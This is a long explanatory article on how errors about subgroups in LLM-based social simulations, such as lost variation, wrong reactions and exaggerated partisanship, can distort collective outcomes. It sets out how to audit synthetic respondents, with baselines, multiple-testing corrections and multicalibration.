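Now suppose the ten people with thresholds 0 to 9 are students, and a simulation gives each of them the students' average, 4.5. Each group's average is still correct, and so is the population average of 49.5. The students' average is still 50 below everyone else's, so the simulation has not exaggerated, compressed or reversed the difference between groups. But nobody has a threshold of 0 any more, so nobody joins a protest that would otherwise have drawn all 100 people. Losing the variation among students is enough to cause this error.

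The damage depends on which ten people lose their variety:

| Thresholds replaced by their average | New threshold | People who join |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 |
| 0 to 9 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 50 to 59 | 54.5 | 50 |
| 90 to 99 | 94.5 | 90 |

Lost variety can also make a simulated protest spread when the real one would have stalled. Suppose ten activists have a threshold of 0, eighty other people have a threshold of 20, and ten students are split evenly between thresholds of 0 and 20. The fifteen people with a threshold of 0 protest, and nobody else joins. If a simulation gives every student the average threshold of 10, the ten activists bring in all ten students, and those twenty protesters bring in everybody else.

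These thresholds are artificial, but smoother distributions have the same problem. Granovetter also considered groups of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. About two people in such a group will protest without waiting for anyone. Halving the standard deviation, which is roughly the loss that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found in synthetic employees' answers, reduces this to about one person in 48,000. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) describes the result as a cascade that chokes at its start. The same reasoning applies to new technologies and social norms. According to *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), small changes in the distribution of thresholds can determine whether everyone adopts them or no one does.

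Real people don't follow a threshold exactly, though, and this can make the outcome much less fragile. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the strict rule with a probability of protesting in each round:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

*T* is the person's threshold, *L* is the percentage already protesting, and a smaller *m* means more random behavior. With *m* at 0.2, people depart from the strict rule only about 3% of the time on average. In 100 groups drawn from Granovetter's bell curve, strict thresholds led to near-total protest in a quarter of the groups, and the protest failed in the rest. With this randomness, nearly every group reached full participation within about 25 rounds.

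Randomness also nearly removes the damage in the first round of the student example, where the formula gives an average of 3.7 protesters with the students' original thresholds and 3.6 when every threshold is 4.5. It helps less in small groups, where fewer people can act out of turn. Outcomes for groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as under the strict rule.

Language-model agents may have too little of this protective randomness. Jang and colleagues found that a model often gives the same answer every time it receives the same persona and question. A simulation can therefore lose both the variety between members of a group and the unpredictability of each member, and real crowds seem to need at least one of these.

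### From individual choices to group results

In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can reproduce classic experiments in which people interact. They built 30 simulations, each changing one social factor, such as whether players can punish those who contribute little to a common fund. They ran every simulation on each of eight models, using five different sets of agents. They then checked whether each effect had the same direction as in the original human study. They also asked the models to predict the direction without simulating anything.

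The best model, GLM-5.3, predicted an average of 27.6 of the 30 directions correctly, but its simulations reproduced only 19.8 and reversed 6.2. Its score, the share of correct directions minus the share of reversed ones, was 0.847 for prediction and 0.453 for simulation. The other seven models scored between 0.140 and 0.307 in simulation, and all seven predicted better than they simulated. Some of that gap may come from memory, since the models have probably read about these well-known studies.

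Zheng and colleagues use the term "bias cascade" for errors that build up between individuals' choices and the group's result. In their example, every statistic about individuals is right, but the group's result is still wrong. Two players each choose 0 or 1 at random. Before the next round, one of them sees the other's choice. A human copies it, while a model picks the opposite. In both cases, each player chooses 1 half the time, but showing the choice raises the rate of coordination from 50% to 100% among humans and lowers it to zero among models.

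Something similar happened in a simulation of a new idea spreading among 16 agents, two of whom adopted it at the start. In one run, half of the agents who heard about the idea adopted it, both in a random network and in one clustered into tight neighborhoods. In the random network, all 14 remaining agents heard about it and seven adopted it. In the clustered network, four agents who linked one neighborhood to the rest did not adopt it, so only eight agents heard about it and four adopted it. The human study, by contrast, had found that clustering helps ideas spread.

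Across the 30 experiments, simulations did worse when more steps lay between the change and the final outcome. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it. The researchers counted the steps by hand, and the pattern has clear exceptions. One of the shortest chains of steps, in which readers vote on a comment that starts with or without an extra upvote, scored zero. In one run, all twelve simulated readers upvoted the comment whatever its starting score. One of the longest chains, about groups that solve problems with only occasional contact, had a perfect score.

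The agents had ages, education levels and personality scores from real survey records, but the study did not report results by subgroup. Drawing a different set of agents made no detectable difference to the results. The people in the pool may have been too similar for a new draw to change the results, or the agents' traits may have had little effect on the models' output. In the second case, the simulation would have no realistic subgroups.

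### Amplified and damped differences

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, measured how interaction changes the size of an initial difference. Their agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Every persona described the same strategic player who wants the highest payoff, and the researchers changed only the format of the description, from a plain paragraph to a descriptive list.

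When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, cooperation fell from 98.2% with the paragraph format to 23.0% with the list format. Against opponents that followed a fixed program, the same change of format shifted cooperation by 27 points on average. Interaction also amplified the difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 46 and 29 points, but reduced it by 9 points for DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher therefore can't assume that interaction will make an initial error larger or smaller.

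The team also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions. After the team rewrote the personas as prose, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action, such as posting or replying, 99.7% of the time, but directed their reposts and replies at the same target only 55.1% of the time. They interacted more across opinion groups, and after 15 rounds the network was clearly less divided. With Claude and DeepSeek, the change in measured division was too small to distinguish from chance.

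This experiment is indirectly relevant to subgroup errors, since it did not test demographic subgroups and compared simulations with each other instead of with people. If the effect of a format change can grow from 27 points to 75, an error of similar size about a group's willingness to cooperate could plausibly grow in the same way.

### The right total from the wrong individuals

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to rerun an experiment that already had human data. Hundreds of people had played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbors in two networks. One was a regular grid of 625 players, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbors each. The agents played in the same networks with the same payoffs.

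The team tried nine open-weight models on the grid and chose Llama 4, whose overall cooperation was closest to people's. It reproduced the early fall in cooperation, the later stable level, and the original study's main finding that cooperation was similar in both networks. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the team chose the model for its match to people's overall cooperation.

| Share of rounds in which a player cooperated | People | Llama 4 agents |
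|---|---|---|
| Grid: average | 0.368 | 0.291 |
| Grid: standard deviation between players | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Uneven network: average | 0.405 | 0.314 |
| Uneven network: standard deviation between players | 0.158 | 0.148 |

On the grid, the agents differed from each other less than half as much as people did. In the uneven network, they differed about as much as people, perhaps because agents with 2 neighbors and agents with 16 faced very different situations.

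The agents also reacted to their neighbors differently than people did. On the grid, after an agent had defected, cooperative neighbors affected its next move in the opposite direction from the human pattern. If a policy works by getting a few people to cooperate so that their neighbors follow, a simulation with this error could wrongly predict that the policy would fail, even though the simulation's total without the policy looks right.

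Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made the spread of behavior more like that of humans in most of the settings, but it didn't correct the agents' reactions. In some runs, the researchers described agents as students or gave their gender, which had little effect, but they did not compare subgroups with their human counterparts.

### A test with political parties

None of these three experiments compares demographic subgroups, and the closest measured case involves political parties. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies and placed 500 of them at a time on a simulated Twitter. The agents read posts, shared news or reposted messages, and decided whom to follow.

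The full persona included the respondent's party, 2020 vote and lists of things the person "loves" or "hates". Things the respondent rated 90 or higher on the survey's 100-point feeling thermometer were listed as loved, and those rated 10 or lower as hated. The researchers removed these statements step by step while keeping each agent's ideology, demographics and main political concerns. They compared the results with the survey and with studies of real Twitter networks.

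| Persona | Gap in warmth between own party and the other | Follows between parties |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 points larger than in the survey | Almost none |
| Without love and hate lists | About the same as in the survey | Still almost none |
| Also without party | Smaller than in the survey | Republicans close to the real networks |
| Also without 2020 vote | Smaller than in the survey | Democrats close too |

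Agents without the love and hate lists would pass a check against the survey, but they form a network split almost completely by party. All simulated Democrats with full personas called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the simulated Republicans said the same of Democrats. Removing the lists did not change these judgments, which softened only when the party label was removed too. A correct answer to one survey question is therefore weak evidence of how agents will treat each other.

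The real networks are imperfect benchmarks because ordinary users may differ from the people in them. One consists of US legislators, 21.5% of whose connections crossed party lines, and the other of people who followed politicians in 2012. But changing only the personas made the difference between almost no cross-party ties and a substantial number, and this happened with all four models tested.

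Michailidis and colleagues suggest that personas make politics too important. A survey records that someone dislikes a party even if they rarely think about it, but the persona turns that answer into an instruction that is always active. Removing the same statements only from the profiles other agents could see had little effect on division, so the division came mostly from how agents were told to behave. Giving agents a love or hatred of soccer didn't reduce the division.

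They also describe a study by Chang and colleagues that did include demographic attributes. In it, language models generated a whole social network at once among personas sampled from the US census. The models greatly overestimated how often people befriend those who share their politics, and politics shaped the networks more than gender, age, race or religion did. The study shows that a model can get the connections between groups wrong, but the personas never interacted.

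### When a small group determines the outcome

Researchers already use simulated agents to study public health, content moderation and platform design. Small groups can determine the result in all three.

Suppose that each patient with a hypothetical disease would infect five other people if nobody were immune, and that the vaccine always works. Overall, 90% of the population is vaccinated, but in one group, which makes up a tenth of the population, only half are. For simplicity, members of this group meet only each other. Each patient there infects 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 others, so the disease spreads. If a simulation gives every group the overall rate of 90%, each patient infects only 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 others and the outbreak dies out. The simulation therefore misses the outbreak in the group most at risk, even though its overall vaccination rate is correct.

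**Misinformation.** Sometimes a false story can spread between two communities only through the few people who connect them. In the clustered network, the idea stopped at these connecting agents. Bilingual immigrants might connect two language communities in this way. If a model makes them too skeptical, the simulated story stops with them, and if it makes them too credulous, the story spreads too far. An error about them can therefore matter a lot even if they are a small share of the population.

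In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi and colleagues (2026) placed a persistently biased minority of agents among neutral ones. The neutral agents' language moved strongly toward the minority's, even in some setups where their stated opinions shifted only moderately. A simulation of misinformation that tracks only numerical opinions could miss this influence. The minority was biased by design, so the study doesn't show how often a model misrepresents a real minority.

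Michailidis and colleagues used a simulated platform that Törnberg and another researcher had built to test changes to social media, with personas that also included love and hate lists. A company might use such a platform to test a feed that shows people more posts from the other party. If the agents almost never follow anyone across party lines, the feed will seem useless even if it would work on real users.

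Large simulations can add another source of error. Calling the model separately for each of a million agents is expensive, so some systems run a limited number of representatives and copy their behavior to similar agents. *APS* (2026) describes a method that checks the copies against additional model calls and corrects the reported total. It leaves the agents' own states unchanged, so they would continue to interact based on the uncorrected behavior. The check also compares the copies with the language model, whose own answers for a group may be wrong.

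No published study appears to start with a measured error about a demographic group, let the agents interact and compare the outcome with what real people did. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, which simulates segregation among White and Black households. They measured how added instructions changed the gap between the two groups' rates of moving away. Instructions to dislike being in the minority widened the gap most consistently, and instructions to prefer integration narrowed it most clearly. But they did not test whether the agents behaved like real White and Black households. The argument that such errors threaten simulations of vaccination or misinformation therefore rests on the logic of threshold models and on experiments with other kinds of error.

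### When individual errors do not matter

Many collective patterns appear with very different kinds of agents, so a modeler can reasonably argue that individual errors need not matter. In the protest example, if five activists with a threshold of 0 join the original 100 people, giving all the students a threshold of 4.5 does not change the outcome. The activists bring in the students, the students bring in the next people, and everyone protests. The error matters only when the protest depends on the students to start.

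Some simulated effects are also consistent. In Zheng and colleagues' study, allowing punishment raised contributions to the common fund on average for each of the eight models and each of the five sets of agents, as it does among people. Liu, Shang and colleagues tested five behavioral rules in a similar game with 268 combinations of model and wording. When they repeatedly drew samples of these combinations, the same rule had the strongest effect in every sample of eight or more. But different wordings of a rule about disliking inequality moved contributions in opposite directions.

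Models can share an error, so their agreement doesn't make a result correct. In another of Zheng and colleagues' simulations, agents tried to choose colors different from their neighbors'. People had done better when the network contained some long-distance links. All eight models did worse on average with such links, and about 88% of the individual runs showed this opposite effect. Adding more agents can't correct a shared error. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) confirmed this for simulated answers.

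The defense works best when the outcome depends on many people's independent contributions, no small group is needed to start or connect the process, and the claim is only about the overall direction. A modeler can check whether the conclusion depends on a group by varying that group's behavior within the plausible range of error and rerunning the simulation. If the conclusion stays the same, an error of that size about that group probably doesn't affect it. The conclusion still needs to agree with human evidence, preferably from similar conditions. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept that matching the total is informative for a limited forecast close to the original experiment, but they consider individual variety and decision rules essential for predicting how people respond to an intervention.

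The defense doesn't apply to claims about the groups themselves. A simulation of a vaccination campaign may predict the national trend correctly under a wide range of assumptions, yet not reliably predict which group will remain unprotected.

### The call for robustness audits

In May 2026, Ye, Cao and colleagues proposed in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that a claim should be no stronger than the tests behind it. Researchers who use a simulation to suggest a hypothesis would need to show only that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, model or random run. To explain why something happens, they would also need to vary the agents' personas, memory and interaction rules. Claims about policies would need the strictest tests, especially in areas such as public health and platform governance, where people could mistake a simulated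 effect for a reliable forecast.

Their audit distinguishes changes that should make no difference, such as rewriting a persona as a list, from changes that represent different social conditions, such as how often like-minded people are connected. A result that changes with the format reflects how the researchers built the simulation, while one that changes with the social conditions may still be sound, but only under the conditions that produce it.

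An audit of this kind would have exposed the 75-point effect of persona format, but it could easily miss a subgroup error that stays the same in every version. If a model always gives students a threshold of 4.5, the protest will fail whether the personas are written in prose or as lists, and with any random seed, so the result will look robust. In their October paper, Ye and colleagues therefore treat agreement with human behavior as a matter that needs separate evidence.

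## How to audit for subgroup errors

An audit compares a model's answers with answers people have already given to the same questions, before anyone relies on the model for new ones. The steps below combine checks from several studies, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

| Step | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| 1. List the estimates the study will report and the error each can tolerate | Errors that would change a conclusion |
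| 2. Choose answered questions close to the new ones | Weakness on this subject or type of question |
| 3. Secure enough human answers in every group | Errors that a small sample would hide in noise |
| 4. Fix the pass rule | Passes that depend on a rule someone chose afterwards |
| 5. Run the model without personas, a demographic lookup and a regression | Personas that add error, and information the model fails to use |
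| 6. Measure the error for every group and every group difference | Errors that cancel in the total |
| 7. Reassign profiles and regroup the answers | Group differences that come from the label alone |
| 8. Change one attribute at a time | Attributes with too much or too little influence |
| 9. Vary the wording, option order and model | Results that depend on arbitrary choices |
| 10. Repeat after every model update | Errors that the old version did not make |

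### Before running the model

A synthetic sample can be accurate for one purpose but not another. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) distinguishes between matching individuals' answers, matching the overall spread of answers, and preserving relationships such as group differences. In the study, four models answered questions about AI while playing real respondents to a 2024 European survey. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to individuals' answers, but other models sometimes matched the spread better. The paper gives no overall score because any weighting of the three measures would be arbitrary and could hide a failure on one of them.

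Earlier surveys can help the auditor decide how much error a study can tolerate. If a decision requires a majority, a 10-point error may be acceptable where past support was near 70%, but not where it was near 55%.

The list of estimates also determines which attributes the personas need. Wang and colleagues cut the profiles in their prompts from 15 attributes to ten, dropping religion among others. The typical model then reproduced only 13% of the real differences between religious groups, down from 23%. Models reproduced differences on the remaining attributes almost as well as before.

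The test questions should resemble the new ones in subject, format and type. The models in that study reproduced differences in savings and debts much better than differences in attitudes, so a test of questions about money would give false assurance about a study of opinions. At least some of the test questions should be newer than the model's training data, because the model may have memorized older results.

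A sample large enough to include a group in the analysis may be far too small to rule out errors for that group. Wang and colleagues included groups with at least 30 valid answers and an *effective sample size* of at least 20, meaning the weighted answers were at least as precise as 20 equally weighted ones. Even 30 equally weighted answers have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

The auditor should split the human data in two, use one part to choose the prompt and fit the baselines, and keep the other for the test. Otherwise the audit will favor settings that happen to suit these particular people.

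It is also important to write down the pass rule before seeing any results. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fixed their measures, comparisons and statistical corrections before they called any model. A useful rule has three outcomes:

- **Pass:** the whole 95% interval for the error lies within the tolerance.
- **Fail:** the whole interval lies outside it.
- **Undecided:** anything else.

Many tests check only whether an error is statistically significant, so a group can pass just because its sample is small. With 30 people in a group, such a test would usually miss a 15-point error. Under the three-outcome rule, the auditor would mark the group as undecided until they had more data.

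### Baselines as tests

Baselines help auditors judge whether the personas caused an error and whether any method could have done better, since the size of the error alone doesn't show either.

**The no-persona baseline** shows what the personas contribute. Suppose that in the earlier three-group example, the model without personas estimates support for the measure at 50%. Its errors for A, B and C are then 0, −10 and +20 points, compared with +2, −15 and +16 with personas. The personas slightly reduce the error for C but increase it for A and B. Taday Morocho and colleagues found similarly mixed effects in real data, which an average across groups would hide.

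The two runs should differ only in the persona. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a survey of 996 Americans that researchers then tried to reproduce. Simulating individuals with demographic personas tripled the error in the distribution of answers, compared with asking the model for the overall result. But the answer format changed along with the persona, so we can't tell which change caused the larger error. Prolific recruits human survey participants, so it has an interest in the result.

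A demographic lookup predicts a person's answer from the answers of people with the same profile. Comparing a model with it shows whether the model adds anything to what demographic attributes reveal on their own. Chen and colleagues built a lookup that used a coarser profile when too few people shared a detailed one, and then, if necessary, the most common answer overall. On the World Values Survey, the lookup matched about 39% of individuals' answers, and no model matched more than 28%.

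**A fitted regression** can combine attributes and earlier answers, so it is a stricter comparison. In a test without demographic profiles, Wang and colleagues' regression came within about 2 points of the real distributions for the whole sample, while the language models were off by 22 to 51 points. If a regression recovers a group difference that the model misses, the attributes and earlier answers contained enough information to predict it. If both miss the difference, those inputs may not contain enough information about that question.

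Both baselines need human answers to the question they predict, so a model that predicts less accurately than they do could still be the best option for a question nobody has answered. But it is unclear why the model would do better on such a question than on those people have answered.

A regression is also a poor standard for judging how much answers vary. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found that their conventional statistical models predicted individuals best and got the averages nearly right, but the models' predictions varied much less than people's answers.

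**A second human sample** shows how well any method could do. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined six kinds of similarity to human data into one score. The best of the 37 language models they tested scored 0.81 out of 1. Real answers from the 100 employees the model was imitating scored 0.89, so about half of the model's shortfall was unavoidable. A statistical model fitted only to other employees scored 0.82, slightly higher than the best language model.

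### Three groups with 400 human answers each

Suppose an auditor has 400 human answers from each of groups A, B and C, and that by luck the sample percentages equal the true ones. The synthetic sample is large enough to ignore its own chance variation. The 95% interval for a group's error is then

*s* − *h* ± 1.96 × √(*h*(1 − *h*) / 400)

where *s* is the synthetic share who say yes and *h* is the human share. The tolerance is 5 points either way.

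| Group | Human | Synthetic | Error (points) | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 52% | +2 | −2.9 to +6.9 | Undecided |
| B | 60% | 45% | −15 | −19.8 to −10.2 | Fail |
| C | 30% | 46% | +16 | +11.5 to +20.5 | Fail |
| Everyone (weighted) | 50% | 50% | 0 | −3.6 to +3.6 | Pass |

The errors for B and C are far too large for sampling noise to explain. The observed error for A could easily be chance, but the true error could be nearly 7 points. The auditor would need about 1,070 answers from group A to pass it with the same 2-point error. The total passes, so an audit that checked only the total would have approved the sample.

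The auditor then counts how many differences between groups the model reproduces, reverses or misses. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, a difference must be at least 5 points and distinguishable from chance.

| Difference | Human | Synthetic | Error (points) | Margin | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | +10 | −7 | −17 | ±6.9 | Reversed |
| B minus C | +30 | −1 | −31 | ±6.6 | Missed |
| A minus C | +20 | +6 | −14 | ±6.6 | Reproduced |

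The one difference counted as reproduced is less than a third as large in the synthetic answers as in the human ones, so the auditor should report the sizes of differences along with the counts. The auditor also has to check pairs of groups whose human answers don't differ, to find differences that exist only in the synthetic answers.

Conclusions about subgroups can get worse even when the average error falls. When Wang and colleagues added demographic profiles to the prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, the model's average error on group differences in the Pew survey fell by 1.9 points, but it got the direction of 104 more differences wrong.

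Results should also be reported separately for each attribute. Across all attributes, about one in nine of the clear synthetic differences pointed the wrong way, but the share was about a quarter for religious affiliation in the Pew survey and almost half for ethnic origin in the other survey.

### The label, the person and the single attribute

To detect label-following, the auditor can repeat Wang and colleagues' test with shuffled profiles. If the answers differ between groups when sorted by the profile in the prompt, but not when sorted by the real person's group, the differences came from the label. The auditor can also run the regression on the same shuffled profiles to see how much label-following to expect from a good predictor.

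This test works only if the prompt contains something about the individual besides the profile, and running it requires sending personal records to a model. In the Pew data, four demographic attributes singled out 0.1% of respondents and eight earlier answers 18%, but all twelve together singled out 90%. An organization with confidential records may therefore prefer to run the test on its own computers.

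Shuffling whole profiles doesn't show which attribute affects the answers, so the auditor changes one attribute, such as "manager" to "not a manager", and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. The auditor can then compare the average change in the answers with the difference between real managers and other employees.

Both figures need the same unit, such as the standard deviation of people's answers. Dividing the change by the variation among the changes can mislead, because a model may respond to the swap almost identically for every persona. If a swap moves every answer by between 0.05 and 0.07 human standard deviations, the effect is tiny, but that calculation would make it look enormous.

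Even in the same unit, the comparison is not quite fair, because the swap changes only the role, while real managers also tend to differ from other employees in age and education. A regression that holds the other attributes constant would give a better human figure. Some swaps also produce unlikely people, such as a retired 20-year-old, and the model's answers for them may be a poor guide to its answers for ordinary personas.

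### Wording, option order and model

Some features of a prompt shouldn't affect the answer. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the options on the General Social Survey, 9.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 10.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's changed. When they ran the identical prompt twice, only 1.1% and 2.6% changed, respectively. Rewriting the list of attributes as a sentence changed about 9% of answers. In a smaller check on the World Values Survey, reversing the options changed 14.3% of Sonnet's answers and 22.6% of Haiku's.

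These changes could cancel out within a group or all push it the same way, so the auditor needs to recalculate every group's error for each version. Li and colleagues found that wording can even change the direction of a group difference. In France, older adults were 1.00 point less lonely than younger adults, but GPT-5.6 Terra simulated them as 0.50 points lonelier with one framing of the prompt and 0.82 points less lonely with another. A researcher who had tried only the second framing might have considered the model fairly accurate.

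A group should pass the audit only if it passes with every reasonable version of the prompt. Testing a second model also helps, although two models can make the same error.

Unusable answers can also be concentrated in particular groups. Li and colleagues got a valid answer to 99% of their 9,000 requests, but the four groups with notably low rates of valid answers were all older adults, simulated by DeepSeek with the same framing. In Chen and colleagues' test, 57% of Llama 8B's stated distributions for the US survey were unusable. Its accuracy was 51% among the usable ones but 22% if the unusable ones count as wrong. An audit that drops such answers without reporting it may judge a group by the few personas for which the model gave usable answers.

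### When an audit makes a thousand comparisons

An audit of 31 questions and 40 groups involves 1,240 tests. Even if the model had no errors, about 62 tests would be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the audit reported 150 errors, a large share could be false alarms, and the auditor couldn't tell which ones from the list.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but each test must meet a threshold of 0.004%. In a group of 400 people whose answers are evenly split, the smallest error that would be flagged rises from about 5 points to about 10, so the audit would miss many real errors of 7 or 8 points. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used the Holm version, which is slightly less strict.

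*False-discovery control* limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported errors instead. The usual method, which Benjamini and Hochberg introduced in 1995, uses each test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the model had no error. It works in three steps:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank *k* a threshold of (*k* / *m*) × 5%.
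3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is no larger than its threshold, and report that test and all those above it in the list.

Here is a made-up example with five tests:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Uncorrected (5%) | Bonferroni (1%) | False-discovery control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Error | Error | Error |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.02 | Error | – | Error |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Error | – | Error |
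| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | Error | – | – |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.05 | – | – | – |

The second test counts as an error even though it misses its own threshold, because the third test meets its threshold. If the method reports 200 errors among the 1,240 tests, no more than about 10 of them should be false on average. This guarantee holds for independent tests and for certain kinds of related ones. Tests in an audit can be related because groups overlap, since the same woman may be Catholic, retired and a rural resident. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli covers any pattern of overlap, but with 1,240 tests it divides every threshold by about 7.7.

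Chen and colleagues applied false-discovery control to their stereotyping index, but it barely changed which results were significant. For Sonnet's single answers, 10 of 12 results on the US survey and all 32 on the international one were significant both before and after the correction. However, the correction accounts only for the number of tests and doesn't remove the upward bias that small samples cause in this index.

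All these corrections make it harder to declare an error, so "no error found" is not enough for a pass. The three-outcome rule keeps the two separate, but it can still wrongly pass some estimates. If 100 estimates all had errors exactly at the tolerance limit, two or three would pass by chance.

The auditor can name in advance the few comparisons that matter most, treat the rest as exploratory, and retest the exploratory findings on new people. Of 62 false alarms, only about three would be significant again.

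### Groups that overlap

An audit can find no error for men, women, younger people or older people and still miss large errors. Suppose these four groups are of equal size:

| Error (points) | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Women | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Both sexes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An audit that tests every combination of attributes soon has too few respondents in each one. Five attributes with 2, 4, 5, 4 and 3 categories make 480 combinations. A survey of 4,000 people would average about eight respondents per combination, with a margin of error of roughly 35 percentage points. Wang and colleagues left most such comparisons out of their audit. They suspect that models have the weakest associations for these groups, so their results may understate the problem.

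*Multicalibration* describes what success across many overlapping groups would look like. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) defined it in *Multicalibration*, a paper on fairness in machine learning. Suppose a model gives each person a probability of answering yes. For every group *S* in a chosen collection, and for every predicted probability *v*, it should satisfy

| share of *S* with prediction *v* who say yes − *v* | ≤ α

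where α is the tolerance, with exceptions for a small fraction of the group. Among Black women for whom the model predicts 70%, for example, about 70% should really say yes, and the same should hold for women, for Black adults and for every other group in the collection. The earlier model that gave everyone in the three-group example a 50% chance fails this test for B and C.

A survey that reports only group percentages needs a weaker property, *multiaccuracy*, which requires the average prediction for each group to be close to the group's real share. In the table above, a model could be multiaccurate for the two sexes and the two age groups but not for their combinations. The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends on which groups are in the collection.

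The number of people needed per group grows slowly with the number of groups. Estimating results for 1,000 groups to within 5 points, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are that close, takes about 1,650 people per group, compared with 385 for a single group. One person can count toward every group they belong to, but a group that makes up 1% of the population would still require a random sample of about 165,000, so this precision is realistic only for groups above some minimum size.

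Auditors can also search for failing groups they didn't list in advance. For each person, they subtract the model's predicted probability of "yes" from the real answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), then train a simple program to predict this error from the person's attributes. If this identifies a group with a large average error, they test that group on people whose data wasn't used in training. Auditors have to consider attributes together, because in the table above neither sex nor age alone predicts the error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that finding a failing group in a rich collection of groups can be as hard as a well-known, difficult machine-learning problem, so a search that finds no failing group doesn't prove that none exists.

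They also gave a procedure that reaches the ideal when human answers are available. For multiaccuracy, it repeatedly finds a group whose average error is too large and shifts all of that group's predictions by that error. If the group makes up a share *w* of the population and its average error is *e*, the shift lowers the average squared error for the whole population by *we*². Correcting one group may increase the average error in an overlapping one, but the population's average squared error falls every time and can't go below zero, so the procedure must end.

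### How the published frameworks compare

Several teams have published frameworks for checking synthetic respondents. They overlap a good deal, but each starts from something different.

| Framework | Starting point | Limit for finding subgroup errors |
|---|---|---|
| D'Ecclesiis and colleagues | The intended use | The user must choose the relevant groups and tolerances |
| Chen and colleagues | A seven-point checklist with baselines and effects on decisions | The stereotyping index does not show which group is wrong |
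| Wang and colleagues | Each estimate the study will report | Leaves out many small groups and combinations |
| Sen and colleagues | The stages of building a simulation | Several stages can contribute to the same error |
| Kumagae and Kaneko | Each respondent's full set of answers | Gives a distance but no direction |
| Rothschild and colleagues | Four general criteria | Sets no numerical standard |

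*Total survey error* is the standard way to classify what can go wrong in a human survey. As Suchecki and Florès explain, it separates errors of representation, such as missing the right people, from errors of measurement, such as recording the wrong answers, and steady bias from random variation. Sen and colleagues (2026) adapted it to simulations by assigning errors to stages in a simulation's design. In a test on votes in the 2024 US election, including attitudes such as party identification and ideology in the persona had the strongest and most consistent effect on accuracy.

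When an audit finds that the model understates support in one subgroup by, say, 15 points, the error could have come from several stages of the simulation. The personas may lack an important attribute, the prompt may be misleading, or the software may be discarding some answers. To find out which, the auditor has to change one stage at a time.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, look for a problem that group percentages can't reveal. A synthetic group might have the right share of people who distrust banks and the right share who skip elections, but combine these answers in ways that real members never do. Their *respondent coverage gap* treats each person's answers to 100 questions as a point. For each real person, it measures the distance to the nearest synthetic respondent and takes the 95th percentile of these distances, so that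 most of the poorly covered people count but a few extreme ones don't dominate. It then divides by the same figure for the distance to the nearest other real person:

coverage gap = 95th percentile, person to nearest synthetic respondent / 95th percentile, person to nearest other person

A value of 1 means that the synthetic respondents are as close to real people as another human sample would be. Kumagae and Kaneko calculated this value separately for subgroups of at least 100 people, each defined by up to eight attributes.

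| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey (US) | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, after matching each question's distribution to people's | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Each answer drawn separately from people's answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model that also matches how pairs of questions are related | 1.04 | 1.09 |

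In these main tests, the language models did worse than a method that built each respondent by drawing every answer separately. The statistical methods had an advantage because they learned from the same people who served as the benchmark. Most of the language models were also small. Some larger models or settings with more reasoning came close to or beat the method of drawing answers separately, but none beat the statistical model in the last row.

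A companion measure reverses the numerator, using the distance from each synthetic respondent to the nearest real person. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.72 on this measure in the World Values Survey, so its respondents stayed close to some typical people and left others without a close match. Qwen3.5 9B scored 1.21 on the election survey, so some of its respondents were unusually far from any real person. The first problem calls for more variety and the second for more realistic combinations of answers. These measures can't replace the group-by-group comparison because they don't show whether a group's support for a policy is too high or too low.

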